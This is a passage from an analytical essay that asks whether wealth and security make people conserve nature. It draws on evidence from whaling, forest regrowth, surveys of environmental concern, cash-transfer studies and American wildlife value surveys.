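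Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) calculated in *Emptying the oceans* that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999. Scientific American reported that more than two million of these died in the Southern Hemisphere. By mid-1962, the industry had killed as many sperm whales as all eighteenth- and nineteenth-century whalers combined, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*.

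Need does not explain all of the killing. Rocha and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union took 534,204 whales and concealed a third of them from the International Whaling Commission, which whaling nations had set up in 1946 to manage the hunt. Alfred Berzin, a Soviet whale scientist, wrote in his memoir that the state rewarded fleets for exceeding their targets, even when they wasted much of what they caught.

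One might expect a single owner of all the whales, with no rivals to fear, to have kept them as a lasting source of income. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973) that this need not be so. Let K be the number of whales the ocean can support, r the fastest rate at which the stock can grow, and δ the return that the owner could earn on other investments. If growth slows steadily as the stock approaches K, and catching whales costs next to nothing, the most profitable number to keep is

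x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

With r at 5 per cent and δ at 3 per cent, the owner keeps a fifth of the original stock. Once δ reaches 5 per cent, the owner makes the most money by killing every whale and investing the proceeds. In practice, the expense of finding the last whales gives them some protection, but crews hunting the more common fin whales could still shoot any blue whale they met. Even without competition or insecurity, an owner with complete control who values the animals only for what they earn may wipe them out if they grow more slowly than money does.

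The table compares the numbers for bison and three groups of whales. The figures for Antarctic blue whales come from Branch, Matsuoka and Miyashita (2004), and those for the humpbacks that breed off Brazil come from Zerbini and colleagues (2019). The sei whale figures are estimates by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), reported by Nitnaware (2026) in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*.

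| Population | Before the heaviest hunting | Low point | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bison | About 30 million | About 1,100 in 1889 | About 20,000 in conservation herds |
| Antarctic blue whale | 239,000 | 360 in 1973 | 1,700 in 1996 |
| Humpbacks off Brazil | 27,000 | 450 in the 1950s | 25,000 |
| Sei whale, mature animals | 90,000 to 150,000 in 1956 | 15,000 in the mid-1970s | 45,000 in 2026 |

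(The 1956 range for sei whales follows from the IUCN's estimate that they are still 50 to 70 per cent below their level in that year.)

Most of the whaling industry closed because whales had become scarce, before there was any general ban. Whalers exhausted the blue whales, then turned to fin whales and then to the smaller sei whales. Britain sent its last fleet to the Antarctic in the early 1960s, the Netherlands stopped a year later, and Norway left before the end of the decade. All three stopped because the voyages were no longer profitable. The International Whaling Commission protected blue and humpback whales in the mid-1960s, when hardly any were left to catch.

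Vegetable oils had by then replaced whale oil in margarine and soap, and makers of lubricants found alternatives to sperm oil after the United States stopped importing it in the early 1970s. These substitutes made it easy to give up whaling for good, although, like kerosene before them, they did not save the whales while hunting was still profitable.

The moral campaign against whaling came late. Roger Payne released his record of humpback songs in 1970, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling in 1972, and Greenpeace began steering small boats between whales and harpoons in 1975. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Several countries that voted for the suspension had only recently joined the commission and had never had a whaling industry.

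The campaign did more than finish off a dying trade, because the moratorium also covered minke whales, the smallest whales the industry hunted, which were still numerous in 1982. In the 1990s the commission's scientists worked out how to set safe catch limits, and the members accepted the method but have never used it to reopen the hunt. Scarcity can't explain this, since the minke stock could stand some hunting. Many people in the countries that supported the ban had evidently come to think it wrong to kill whales. But their governments gave up very little by agreeing with them. Of the countries with more to lose, Norway objected and carried on whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting in its own waters.

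### Forests that grow back

The most hopeful evidence for the premise comes from forests. In many countries, people cleared forest for centuries and then the trees returned. Geographers call the turning point a forest transition. Forest covered about 3 per cent of Denmark around 1800 and covers about 15 per cent now. Woods have also regrown across much of New England, where nineteenth-century farmers had cleared most of the land.

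*Forest transitions* (2005), by Thomas Rudel and colleagues, describes two ways forests grow back. In the first, cities offer better wages, farmers abandon their steepest and poorest fields, and trees grow there without anyone planning it. In the second, wood becomes scarce, its price rises, and governments and landowners plant trees. Neither route requires anyone to care more about forests. New England mostly followed the first, because its farmers could not compete with the Midwest. Denmark followed the second, as its government fenced and replanted woods because the country was running out of timber.

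Another objection is that a country may regrow its own forest by buying timber and food from places that are still clearing theirs. Meyfroidt, Rudel and Lambin tested this in *Forest transitions, trade, and the global displacement of land use* (2010). They studied seven developing countries whose forests had recently begun to expand and calculated how much land abroad was used to supply their imports. The wood trade alone offset 74 per cent of the regrowth. Because these countries also exported farm goods grown on their own land, the offset fell to 22 per cent when farming was included. In the last five years of the study, the combined offset was 52 per cent and rising.

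*Deforestation displaced* (Pendrill and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for a larger group of countries, with imports offsetting about a third of the forest gained. So the objection is right that imports offset some of the gain, but on these estimates most of it was real. Even so, a eucalyptus plantation is a poor substitute for old forest if the aim is to protect wildlife.

Animals have fared worse. In *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation*, Wiebe and Wilcove (2025) combined maps of forest loss with trade records and the ranges of forest animals to estimate how much habitat disappeared between 2001 and 2015 to supply 24 developed countries. Imports by those countries caused over 13 per cent of the worldwide range loss among forest-dependent vertebrates, EcoWatch reports, and on average each country did 15 times as much harm abroad as at home. Wiebe told the environmental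 news service Mongabay that the researchers had expected some outsourcing, but not so much compared with the harm at home.

The average does not describe every country, because six of the 24 did more harm at home than abroad. A country that cleared its forests centuries ago has few forest animals left to harm, so its ratio will be high even if its imports are modest. Consumers in rich countries are not responsible for all the clearing. *The global deforestation footprint of agriculture and forestry* (West, Rabeschini and colleagues, 2025) lists Brazil, Indonesia and China alongside the United States and Europe as the economies behind most of the deforestation that can be traced to particular goods.

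Even so, the finding weakens the premise. If people in rich countries had come to value forests much more, they would presumably object to losing them in Borneo as well as at home. Some do, and the European Union has passed a law against importing goods grown on newly cleared land. But most shoppers never see the distant forest, much as Thomas's townspeople never saw the slaughterhouse.

### Protected places and species at risk today

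Governments now protect more of the planet than ever before. In August 2026 protected areas covered 17.36 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81 per cent of the sea, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas* (2026), the official database. The figures rise to 18.45 and 10.03 per cent if they include other places managed in ways that conserve nature, such as some military training grounds and community forests. Coverage at sea was 8.6 per cent in 2024, according to Oceanographic Magazine's *10% of the ocean now protected*, and has quickly grown since then by an area larger than the European Union.

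Governments have promised to protect 30 per cent of land and of sea by 2030. To do so, they would have to triple the protected area of the sea in four years, and IUCN warns that coverage alone is "insufficient" without good management. Pike and colleagues, in *Ocean protection quality is lagging behind quantity* (2024), examined the 100 largest marine protected areas and found that only about a third of their total area had rules strict enough to protect wildlife well. Much of the rest allows industrial fishing or has little protection in practice. On land, Joppa and Pfaff found that governments have tended to protect places that few people wanted to farm.

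The number of species listed as threatened with extinction has also gone up. The IUCN updated its Red List, the main international register of extinction risk, on 3 December 2026. The list now covers 180,090 species, of which 50,633 are threatened, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). Fourteen months earlier, it covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646 were threatened, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

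These totals are a poor measure of whether things are getting worse. The threatened share was 28 per cent on both dates, and the count rose largely because biologists had assessed more species. Even so, one of the new assessments, the first complete survey of freshwater snails and mussels, found 44 per cent of them at risk. Following the same animals over time is safer, and on that measure the record for large mammals is mixed. Svenning and colleagues estimate that nearly half of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are threatened, and hunting is still emptying forests of animals across much of the tropics.

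The same researchers describe a strong recovery in richer regions. Since the early 1960s, the number of beavers in Europe has grown more than 160-fold, the European bison has increased about as much, and deer, wild boar and wolves have spread. These increases are so large partly because the starting numbers were tiny. Still, Europeans became richer and safer over those sixty years and, according to Svenning and colleagues, more tolerant of large animals, so this part of the record fits the premise best. Over the same period, though, European farmers were also abandoning hill land, and Europeans were importing more of their food.

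### Conserving with little power

If people protected nature because they had power and security, societies with little of either should rarely have protected it. The extinction of the moa shows that such societies did not always live in balance with the animals around them before stronger outsiders arrived, although many writers have claimed that they did.

Anthropologists have looked for conservation among living hunters. A small group with simple weapons may leave plenty of animals alive without trying to, so Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie, in *Conservation and subsistence in small-scale societies* (2000), counted a practice as conservation only if it prevented or reduced the depletion of a resource and people had designed it to do so. By that standard they found conservation uncommon, though many societies managed their land in ways that favoured useful plants and animals. In the early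 1990s, Michael Alvard followed Piro hunters in Peru to see whether they spared the species that breed slowly and suffer most from hunting. He found that they did not spare these species and shot whatever gave the most meat for the time spent, including monkeys and tapirs that were already becoming rare nearby.

In *No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) searched for the research behind a statistic that seemed to suggest the opposite, and found none. For about twenty years, campaigners, officials and scientists had repeated that Indigenous peoples' lands hold 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity. Forests News' *Call to conservation community* reports that the figure probably began as a misquotation. Nobody could have measured it, because biodiversity includes genes, species and whole ecosystems, which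 can't be added up in a single unit, and scientists have yet to describe most species.

The researchers, some of whom are Indigenous, wanted to protect the cause that the 80% figure was meant to serve. They explained in *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found* (2024) that sceptics had begun to ask why so many species were declining if Indigenous peoples looked after such a large share of them. Alex Shankland, who works on territorial rights in Brazil, accepted the research but called the headline "very unhelpful" in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity* (2024).

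Indigenous peoples own or manage about a quarter of the world's land surface, including about 40 per cent of protected areas and ecologically intact landscapes (Garnett et al., 2018). Sze and colleagues (2022) compared Indigenous lands in the tropics with unprotected land that was similar in slope, distance from towns and other features, and found about a fifth less deforestation on the Indigenous lands. Some of this difference may reflect small populations or a lack of roads that the matching missed. But many communities have fought loggers and miners to keep their forests, often at great risk and with far less power than their opponents.

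Some cases of deliberate restraint are also well documented. The Huna Tlingit of Alaska used to gather gull eggs at Glacier Bay. Eugene Hunn and colleagues (2003) recorded the Tlingit rule of taking eggs from nests with one or two and leaving nests with three or more alone. A gull that has just begun to lay will replace the eggs it loses, while one with a full clutch has usually started to incubate, so the rule let people eat well without reducing the number of chicks by much. It met Smith and Wishnie's standard. It depended on people who knew the birds closely and expected to want eggs again the following year, not on great power or wealth.

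## Whether richer and safer people care more about nature

We can't tell from the history of bison, whales and forests whether wealth and safety made people care more about nature, because scarcity, substitutes and cheap land explain so much of what people did. Researchers can instead ask people in rich and poor countries how much they care, or watch what poor people do to the forest around them after they receive money.

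### Two theories of why wealth might matter

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the best-known theory, postmaterialism, in the 1970s. He argued that people raised in material security give more weight to self-expression, freedom and quality of life, and less to income and public order. He thought people want most whatever is scarce, and largely keep the priorities they form while growing up. So a woman who went hungry as a child and became rich at fifty would still worry about prices, but her daughter, who never went hungry, would have more attention for rivers and forests.

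Survey researchers usually measure postmaterialism by asking people to pick the two most important goals for their country from a list of four. Two of the goals are materialist (fighting rising prices and maintaining order) and two are postmaterialist (protecting free speech and giving people more say in government). None of the four mentions nature, so if postmaterialists care more about nature, that is a finding and not a result of how the term is defined.

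The affluence hypothesis, which is simpler, says that richer people and nations care more about the natural environment, whatever the reason. Franzen and Meyer, in *Environmental Attitudes in Cross-National Perspective* (2010), give the economist's version, in which people want more of a healthy environment as their incomes rise, just as they want more living space or holidays, and their values don't have to change. In the formula for willingness to pay, W = kY^e, wealth raises Y, whereas in Inglehart's theory a secure childhood raises k.

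If concern for nature depends on what people can afford, it should rise and fall with their current income, and so drop in recessions. If it depends on upbringing, it should change slowly, as more secure generations replace less secure ones, and a recession should reduce it only slightly. Both theories could be true, as Franzen and Meyer point out, but wealth changes what people value only in Inglehart's.

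Inglehart amended his theory when early results from the World Values Survey, a series of international polls he directed, showed high concern in some poor countries too. He argued that people there were reacting to objective problems, such as dirty water and eroded soil, while people in rich countries cared because their values had shifted. The sociologist Steven Brechin objected that nobody could refute the amended theory, since it would fit high concern in any country, rich or poor. Another sociologist, Riley Dunlap, thought that concern had spread around the world and no longer depended on wealth.

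### Surveys that find more concern in richer countries

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) asks random samples of people in many countries the same questions, and it asked about the environment in 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020. *The development of global environmental concern during the last three decades* (Franzen and Bahr, 2024) analyses the latest round, which covered 29 countries with just over half of the world's population.

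Franzen and Bahr's index of concern combines nine questions. Three ask whether people would accept much higher prices, much higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment, and another asks whether they do what is right for it even when that takes more money or time. The other five ask about statements that a concerned person should reject, for example that modern science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of living. They rescaled the total to run from 0 to 100.

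Switzerland came first with 61.8, as it had in every earlier round, and Slovakia and Thailand tied for last with 40.4. The correlation between a country's score and its income per head was 0.75. Franzen and Meyer had found 0.80 among 26 countries in 2000, so the pattern has lasted for at least twenty years.

However, only 18 per cent of the variation in concern lay between countries; the rest lay between people in the same country. National wealth explained about 65 per cent of the variation between countries, or roughly 12 per cent of the total. Within countries, people whose household income was one standard deviation above the national average scored only 0.018 standard deviations higher on concern. The equivalent figure for national income, measured on a logarithmic scale, was 0.34, nearly twenty times as large.

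This is a problem for the affluence hypothesis. If people care more about nature because they have money to spare, a rich Slovak should care more than a poor one, much as people in rich countries care more than people in poor countries. The method explains some of the gap, because Franzen and Bahr compared people with the same education and the same trust in others and in institutions, and richer people tend to have more of both. People with a university degree scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on concern than people with only primary schooling. Using different controls, Franzen and Meyer had found a larger effect of household income in 1993 and 2000, but it was still only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

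The security that matters may also be shared across a country. A poor household in Zurich has health insurance, a state pension and clean tap water, none of which shows up in its income. National wealth would then have its effect by making everyone in the country safer. That explanation fits the premise about security better than the economist's version of the affluence hypothesis does. But the surveys can't separate the effect of safety from that of everything else rich countries have in common.

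Inglehart's theory fits the data on individuals fairly well. In the 2020 data, postmaterialism had more than six times the effect of household income on environmental concern. Franzen and Meyer found that each postmaterialist goal a person chose was associated with about one extra point on a scale from 9 to 45, roughly twice the difference they found for a standard deviation of income. But living in a country with many postmaterialists made no further difference to people's concern.

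The national pattern is less solid than a correlation of 0.75 suggests. Many of the lowest scores come from formerly communist countries, including Russia, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, which differ from Switzerland in much more than income. China scored 50.8 and Italy 49.3, although Italians are far richer. Franzen and Bahr's analysis began with only 28 countries, most of them rich. When they added political leanings to their model, they had to drop China and Taiwan, where respondents weren't asked about their politics, and the estimated effect of national wealth rose sharply, from 0.34 to 0.62.

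A better test is to follow one country as it gets richer. In the United States, the index was 54.7 in 1993, 52.6 in 2000, 50.3 in 2010 and 54.2 in 2020. Income per head grew by about half over that period, but the index ended almost where it started. The share of Americans who said they were willing to pay much higher prices for the environment fell from 52 to 42 per cent.

In the United States, concern may have risen in one party and fallen in the other, with little effect on the average. Republicans scored 0.61 standard deviations below otherwise similar Democrats, while income, age and even education made no significant difference. But the average for all the countries in the survey also changed little, from 52.7 in 1993 to 51.9 in 2020, though the set of countries changed between rounds.

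Franzen and Meyer also list how fast each country's economy grew between 1993 and 2000. Of the 17 countries with complete figures, 15 grew richer, but concern rose in only two of them, Japan and Ireland. Across all 17, growth and the change in concern have a correlation of 0.75. Nearly all of this apparent support for the affluence hypothesis comes from Ireland, where income per head grew by 74 per cent in seven years and concern rose more than anywhere else. Without Ireland, the correlation is 0.29.

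Children make an interesting comparison because they neither earned their family's money nor pay its taxes. In 2023, pupils taking TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, rated for the first time how far they agreed with statements such as "I care about the protection of plants and animals". In *Endangering just sustainabilities* (2026), Pietsch, Eryilmaz and colleagues analysed the answers of 698,348 pupils in 65 countries, mostly aged nine to ten or thirteen to fourteen. Those from homes with at least 100 books valued nature more, with an effect size of 0.08 among the younger pupils and 0.07 among the older.

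Those effects are small, and they varied a good deal between countries. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was 0.04 in countries with a less free press, 0.085 in countries with a freer press but a national income below about 36,600 dollars per head, and 0.14 in countries with both a freer press and a higher income. But in the main analysis, national income on its own did not change the strength of the link. Pietsch and colleagues suggest that a free press supplies information that better-off families are quicker to use.

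The number of books at home is a weak measure of wealth, as the researchers acknowledge, because it leaves out parents' income, education and jobs. A badly paid teacher may own more books than a prosperous builder. If the books reflect schooling and a habit of reading, the study is evidence that knowledge makes children care about nature, and much weaker evidence about the effect of money or safety. The adult surveys support this reading, since education mattered far more in them than household income. Children from homes with many books may also just be better at guessing which answer an adult would like.

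### Surveys that find the opposite

Dunlap and his fellow sociologist Richard York argued in 2008 that the apparent link between wealth and environmental concern came from poor measures. A 1992 Gallup survey of 24 countries had found that people in poorer countries were often more worried. Dunlap and York examined three rounds of the World Values Survey and found no consistent relationship between national wealth and concern. They thought Inglehart and others had combined answers that did not belong together. Among more than 40,000 respondents, willingness to make economic sacrifices had a correlation of only 0.04 with how serious they thought environmental problems were.

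The same complaint applies in part to the ISSP index, whose nine questions also fall into two groups. Franzen and Bahr checked this by repeating their analysis with only the questions about personal sacrifice, and concern was still higher in richer countries. Dunlap and York accepted that this narrower kind of concern rose with wealth in the ISSP data. The dispute is over whether willingness to pay should be used to measure concern in general.

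Some researchers have found that greater wealth is associated with less concern for the environment. Pietsch and colleagues describe a study of 38 countries by Givens and Jorgenson (2011), in which people in richer countries were less concerned, while fast economic growth and rising carbon emissions were both associated with more concern. *A Panel Regression Study on Multiple Predictors of Environmental Concern* combines rounds of the World Values Survey and the ISSP to study changes within 82 countries. It also reports that wealth was associated with less concern, and that people grew more concerned where there was more environmental damage.

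*Divergent roads* (2019), an analysis of 164,664 people in 80 countries between 1990 and 2009, challenges Inglehart's theory more directly. If security in childhood produces concern for nature, each new generation in rich countries should care more than the last. Instead, concern stagnated or declined in the younger generations of rich countries and grew steadily in middle-income ones.

Education explains much of the difference. As rich countries grew richer, more educated people tended to become more concerned and less educated people less concerned. In middle-income countries, concern rose with wealth at every level of education. So wealth may raise concern up to a point, after which its effect depends on who is getting richer and how educated they are. This would also help explain why the American average stayed flat.

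*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, reports on the largest recent survey, in which nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries were interviewed about climate change. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming. The share was lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.47 between willingness and income per head, according to a summary with the same title. In the poorest fifth of countries, 78 per cent were willing.

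The researchers gave Carbon Brief two possible reasons. Rich countries still depend heavily on fossil fuels, so their people may expect moving away from them to be expensive and drastic. These countries can also cope better with a hotter climate, so their people may have less to fear from it. Willingness was significantly higher in the countries that warming affects most, according to the University of Bonn (2024).

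*Underestimation of personal carbon footprint inequality in four diverse countries*, a smaller survey of Denmark, India, Nigeria and the United States, found a similar contrast. Support for climate policies was highest in India and lowest in the United States. A person's income group made no statistically significant difference, which again suggests that country matters more than household income.

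### How the question changes the answer

Much of the disagreement arises because surveys asked different questions. When asked how serious a problem is, people tend to express more concern in poor countries, where more of them have to drink polluted water and breathe smoke. In an international survey that measured perceived danger and willingness to contribute separately, people in richer countries were more willing to contribute but less likely to think the damage was very dangerous. They may have seen less danger because they trusted their country to cope.

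Security can therefore lower worry without making anyone care less about nature. A farmer who fears that drought will ruin her is worried about herself. If she stops worrying after she buys crop insurance, we can't conclude anything about how much she cares about the local birds. The analogy with conservation depends on people caring about something other than their own safety, so answers to questions about worry are weak evidence for or against it.

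Answers to questions about payment depend on whether people are asked for a sum of money or a share of their income. Since willingness to pay seems to grow more slowly than income, richer people may offer more money but a smaller share of what they earn. This could explain some of the negative correlation that Andre and colleagues found, and of the positive one in the ISSP, even if richer and poorer people have the same values. Answers also depend on what people are asked to give. A survey that Dunlap and York cite found that people in poor countries were more willing to give their time, while people in rich countries were more willing to pay higher taxes.

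Asking people to rank the environment against jobs or growth is also a problem, because the answer depends on how badly they need work. An unemployed miner who puts jobs first may love the forest as much as a professor who puts the forest first. The ISSP index includes two questions like this. On one, it scores people as less concerned if they agree that protecting the environment requires economic growth, though someone who wants a sewage works for her town might well agree.

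Hardly any of these questions are about wild nature itself. None of the ISSP's nine questions mentions animals, and a person can favour clean air and a stable climate purely for the sake of people. The pupils' questions and surveys of attitudes to wildlife come closer.

### What recessions did to concern

A recession makes people poorer and less secure within months, too quickly for upbringing to explain a change in their concern for nature. If that concern falls with the economy and then recovers, it must depend partly on present circumstances.

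The ISSP round of 2010 followed the worst financial crisis in decades. Between 2000 and 2010 the index fell in 19 of the 24 countries that took part in both rounds, and Franzen and Bahr suggest that the crisis had turned people's attention to the economy. In Japan, the share of respondents who rejected the statement that people worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 47 per cent in 2000 to 35 per cent in 2010, then rose to 53 per cent in 2020.

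Other parts of the series don't fit so well. Concern had already slipped in most countries between 1993 and 2000, when nearly all of their economies were growing. In Portugal it rose from 38.5 to 47.0 between 2000 and 2010, although its economy did badly for most of that time. The 2020 round took place largely during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had caused another deep recession, yet concern had risen almost everywhere since 2010. Franzen and Bahr think the pandemic may have kept it from rising further. That is possible but hard to check with four surveys in twenty-seven years.

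American data are more frequent. Gallup regularly asks Americans whether the country should put the environment or economic growth first. In March 2009, 51 per cent chose growth and 42 per cent chose the environment, the first time growth had led in the 25 years Gallup had been asking. By 2019, after a long recovery, 65 per cent chose the environment. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen (2011) compared American states during the crisis and found that where unemployment rose, people searched the internet less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". This comparison is more convincing than the national trend because people in all the states were reading much the same national news.

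The United States was about as powerful in 2009 as in 2007, but many Americans were suddenly afraid of losing their jobs and homes. So the dip in support for putting the environment ahead of growth is some of the better evidence that security matters separately from power. It is less clear that anyone's values changed. Most Americans who put growth first in 2009 probably still cared about nature, and they seem to have returned to their old priorities once they felt safer.

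### Giving poor people money

Surveys compare people who differ in many ways besides wealth. A better test of money's effect would be to give it to some villages and not to others that are otherwise the same. Two governments have come close to doing this by accident, through anti-poverty programmes, unrelated to conservation, that paid poor families to send their children to school or take them for health checks.

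In *Conditional cash transfers to alleviate poverty also reduced deforestation in Indonesia* (2020), Paul Ferraro and Rhita Simorangkir studied a programme that the Indonesian government introduced in stages. They compared trends in forest loss between villages that had joined and villages still outside it. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed similar trends without the programme, so they adjusted for the weather and for lasting differences between villages.

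In *The Ecological Footprint of Poverty Alleviation*, Alix-Garcia, McIntosh and colleagues (2013) studied a cash program in Mexico. The government scored every village for poverty and admitted those above a cut-off. Villages just above the cut-off were barely poorer than those just below it, so a sudden jump in deforestation at the cut-off is probably due to the money.

| | Indonesia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
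| Size of the payments | 15 to 20% of a poor household's consumption | About a third of household income |
| Places studied | 7,468 forested villages, 2008–2012 | 58,587 forested localities, 2000–2003 |
| Comparison | Villages in the programme and villages outside it | Villages just poor enough to qualify and villages just too well off |
| Effect on forest | 30% less tree cover lost | Chance of any clearing roughly doubled, from 4.9% |

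Neither number is very precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Indonesia runs from 10 to 50 per cent, and an earlier draft, *Environmental Consequences of Poverty Alleviation Programs*, gave an estimate of 16.9 per cent. In Mexico some of the basic estimates were significant only at the 10 per cent level. Still, the Mexican team found no jump in forest cover at the cut-off before the programme began, and no jump in clearing at false cut-offs elsewhere on the scale. Among places that were clearing forest anyway, the programme raised the rate of clearing by 15 to 33 per cent.

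The Indonesian villagers seem to have cleared less forest because a poor harvest was less of a threat to them. Simorangkir explained in The World's *Anti-poverty program in Indonesia also helps save forests, study shows* (2020) that people there clear extra land when they expect a poor harvest, and a regular payment takes away the need. The data were consistent with this, since the cash appeared to work as insurance when the rains came late. Families also seem to have bought goods at the market instead of taking them from the forest. About half of the forest saved was primary forest, the most valuable kind for wildlife.

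Because a Mexican programme that raised families' incomes began with a randomised trial, Alix-Garcia and colleagues could see what the extra money changed. Households ate noticeably more beef and milk, which take far more land to produce than beans, so someone had to clear pasture for the cattle.

The damage showed up mainly in remote villages, but the researchers think this is partly because their comparison misses damage where villages trade with one another. Suppose the payments raise each village's demand for land by τ, and η villages share a market. Each village then meets only τ/η of its own extra demand, and the others supply the rest. That extra demand reaches villages with and without the programme alike, so comparing them detects only τ/η. With ten villages in the market, the study would find a tenth of the true effect. Where the roads are so bad that each village feeds itself,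 η is 1 and the comparison detects the whole effect.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the good news from Indonesia. If villagers bought food and timber instead of clearing land, someone elsewhere may have cleared land to produce them. Simorangkir told Mongabay (2020) that one reason for the different results was beef, most of which Indonesia imports. An Indonesian family that eats more beef may therefore be adding to deforestation in another country, which a study of Indonesian villages would not detect.

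The two programmes also reached different people. In a later presentation, Ferraro and Simorangkir (2022) noted that the Mexican method measures the effect only in villages near the cut-off, which are the least poor of those that qualified. For the very poor, a little money may mostly replace the forest as a safety net, while slightly better-off families can begin to eat like the middle class. This would explain the studies' different results, but nobody has yet tested it across several countries with the same method.

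Alix-Garcia and colleagues also report that across Mexico, deforestation was low in the poorest places, higher in moderately poor ones and low again in better-off ones. Villages near the cut-off for the payments were in the range where richer places cleared less. Anyone who read the pattern as cause and effect would therefore have expected the extra income to reduce clearing there, but the payments increased it. The same difficulty in inferring cause affects many comparisons between rich and poor.

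Neither team measured how villagers felt about the forest, and both could explain their results without a change in feeling. The Indonesians no longer had to use the forest as insurance, and the Mexicans could afford more beef. Both effects appeared within a few years of the first payments, too soon for any child to have grown up with the security that Inglehart thought would change people's values.

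## Attitudes to wild animals when danger recedes and when it returns

Unlike the studies of cash payments, studies of wildlife have involved researchers asking people directly how they feel about wild animals. Wolves, bears and big cats are especially useful for testing the effect of security because they are among the few parts of nature that can still kill a person or ruin a herder. Wolves have also returned to parts of Europe after an absence of a century or more, so researchers can see what happens to people's tolerance when some of the danger comes back.

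### Measuring domination and mutualist values

Much of this research uses two scales that Michael Manfredo, Tara Teel and others developed at Colorado State University. One measures domination, the view that wildlife is a resource for human use, and the other measures mutualism, the view that wild animals are fellow members of a community who deserve care. Respondents rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Social value shift in favour of biodiversity conservation in the United States* lists ten statements for domination, such as "Fish and wildlife are on earth primarily for people to use", and nine for mutualism, such as "I view all living things as part of one big family".

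*Hawaii State Report* (Dietsch, Don Carlos and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into four types by their average scores on domination and mutualist values, counting an average above 4.5 as high. "Traditionalists" score high only on domination, "mutualists" only on mutualist values, and "pluralists" on both. "Distanced" people score low on both, often because wildlife matters little to them.

Two of the domination statements say that people may kill an animal if they think it threatens their life or property. A rancher who loses calves every spring and a dentist who has never seen a wolf could care equally about wolves but respond differently to those two statements. A falling domination score may therefore mean only that people feel safer, and a rising mutualist score is better evidence that they have come to care more about animals.

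### American states in 2004 and 2018

Manfredo, Teel and colleagues surveyed 43,949 people across the United States in 2017 and 2018, by post and through online panels. In *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020), they found that states with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers had more mutualists and fewer traditionalists. Nationally, 35 per cent of people were mutualists and 28 per cent were traditionalists (Guiden, 2019, *Study*).

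The types predict opinions about policy well, at least for whole states. Manfredo, Berl and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing social values to wildlife conservation decisions*, scored each state by dividing its number of mutualists by the combined number of mutualists and traditionalists. California scored 0.741 and North Dakota 0.275. The score had a correlation of −0.907 with support for killing wolves that attack livestock and 0.784 with support for putting environmental protection ahead of economic growth. Correlations between state averages are usually much stronger than correlations between individuals, because averaging removes most of the personal differences.

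Within a state, traditionalists can even have higher incomes than mutualists. In Hawaii, 34 per cent of traditionalists lived in households earning at least 100,000 dollars a year, compared with 23 per cent of mutualists, and traditionalists were also more likely to have an advanced degree. Hawaii's mutualists were younger, which may explain some of the difference, and the sample had only 671 people. But the earlier surveys of environmental concern showed a similar contrast, in that national wealth mattered far more than household income.

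The team had also surveyed 19 mostly western states in 2004. Manfredo, Teel and Henry (2009), in *Linking Society and Environment*, used that survey to argue that income, education and city life were moving people from domination to mutualist values. They compared different people at one time, so the change over time was a prediction. By 2018, values in those states had shifted in the predicted direction, with the share of traditionalists down 5.7 percentage points and the share of mutualists up 4.7.

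Manfredo, Teel and colleagues (2020) later matched the two samples more closely. Averaged across states, their figures show a bigger fall in traditionalists, of 7.3 points, and a rise in mutualists of 4.8 points. The distanced group grew by 2.5 points. In Colorado, the share of traditionalists fell by 6 points while that of mutualists stayed at 35 per cent. On average, then, about a third of the fall in traditionalists was matched by growing indifference to wildlife, as one would expect if some people had stopped needing or fearing wild animals.

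States also differed widely. The share of mutualists rose by nearly 12 points in both Nevada and Utah but hardly changed in Washington or Hawaii, and traditionalists remained close to half the population in Wyoming and North Dakota. Where the urban share of a state's population was ten points higher, the share of mutualists was about six points higher. Once the researchers accounted for urbanization, a state's economic output made no clear difference. They ran this analysis at a reviewer's request and advised caution, since 19 states are too few to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together.

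### From less danger to more sympathy

*Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path* proposes an explanation for the change. As Americans became richer, better educated and more urban, they moved away from the dangers of wildlife and stopped depending on it for food. With less direct contact, they became more inclined to see animals as having human traits. Films, advertisements and children's books encouraged this by giving animals names, families and conversations. People then began to include wild animals in their own moral community.

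This explanation links three of the mechanisms that the farmer and her wolves illustrated. The animals stop being a threat and stop being useful, and both changes help people care more about them. But safety produces this concern only when combined with a human tendency to see other creatures as something like people, and with a culture that encourages that tendency.

The researchers call the sequence a hypothesis, and have tested some parts better than others. The table sets out the evidence for each step.

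| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Income, education and city life reduce danger and dependence | Inferred; the surveys used income, education and city life as indicators |
| People with less contact see animals as more human-like | Weak link with income, education and city life among individuals, moderate link among states |
| Seeing animals as human-like leads to mutualist values | Strong link, but little evidence about which comes first |
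| Mutualist values lead to opposition to killing wildlife | Strong link among states |

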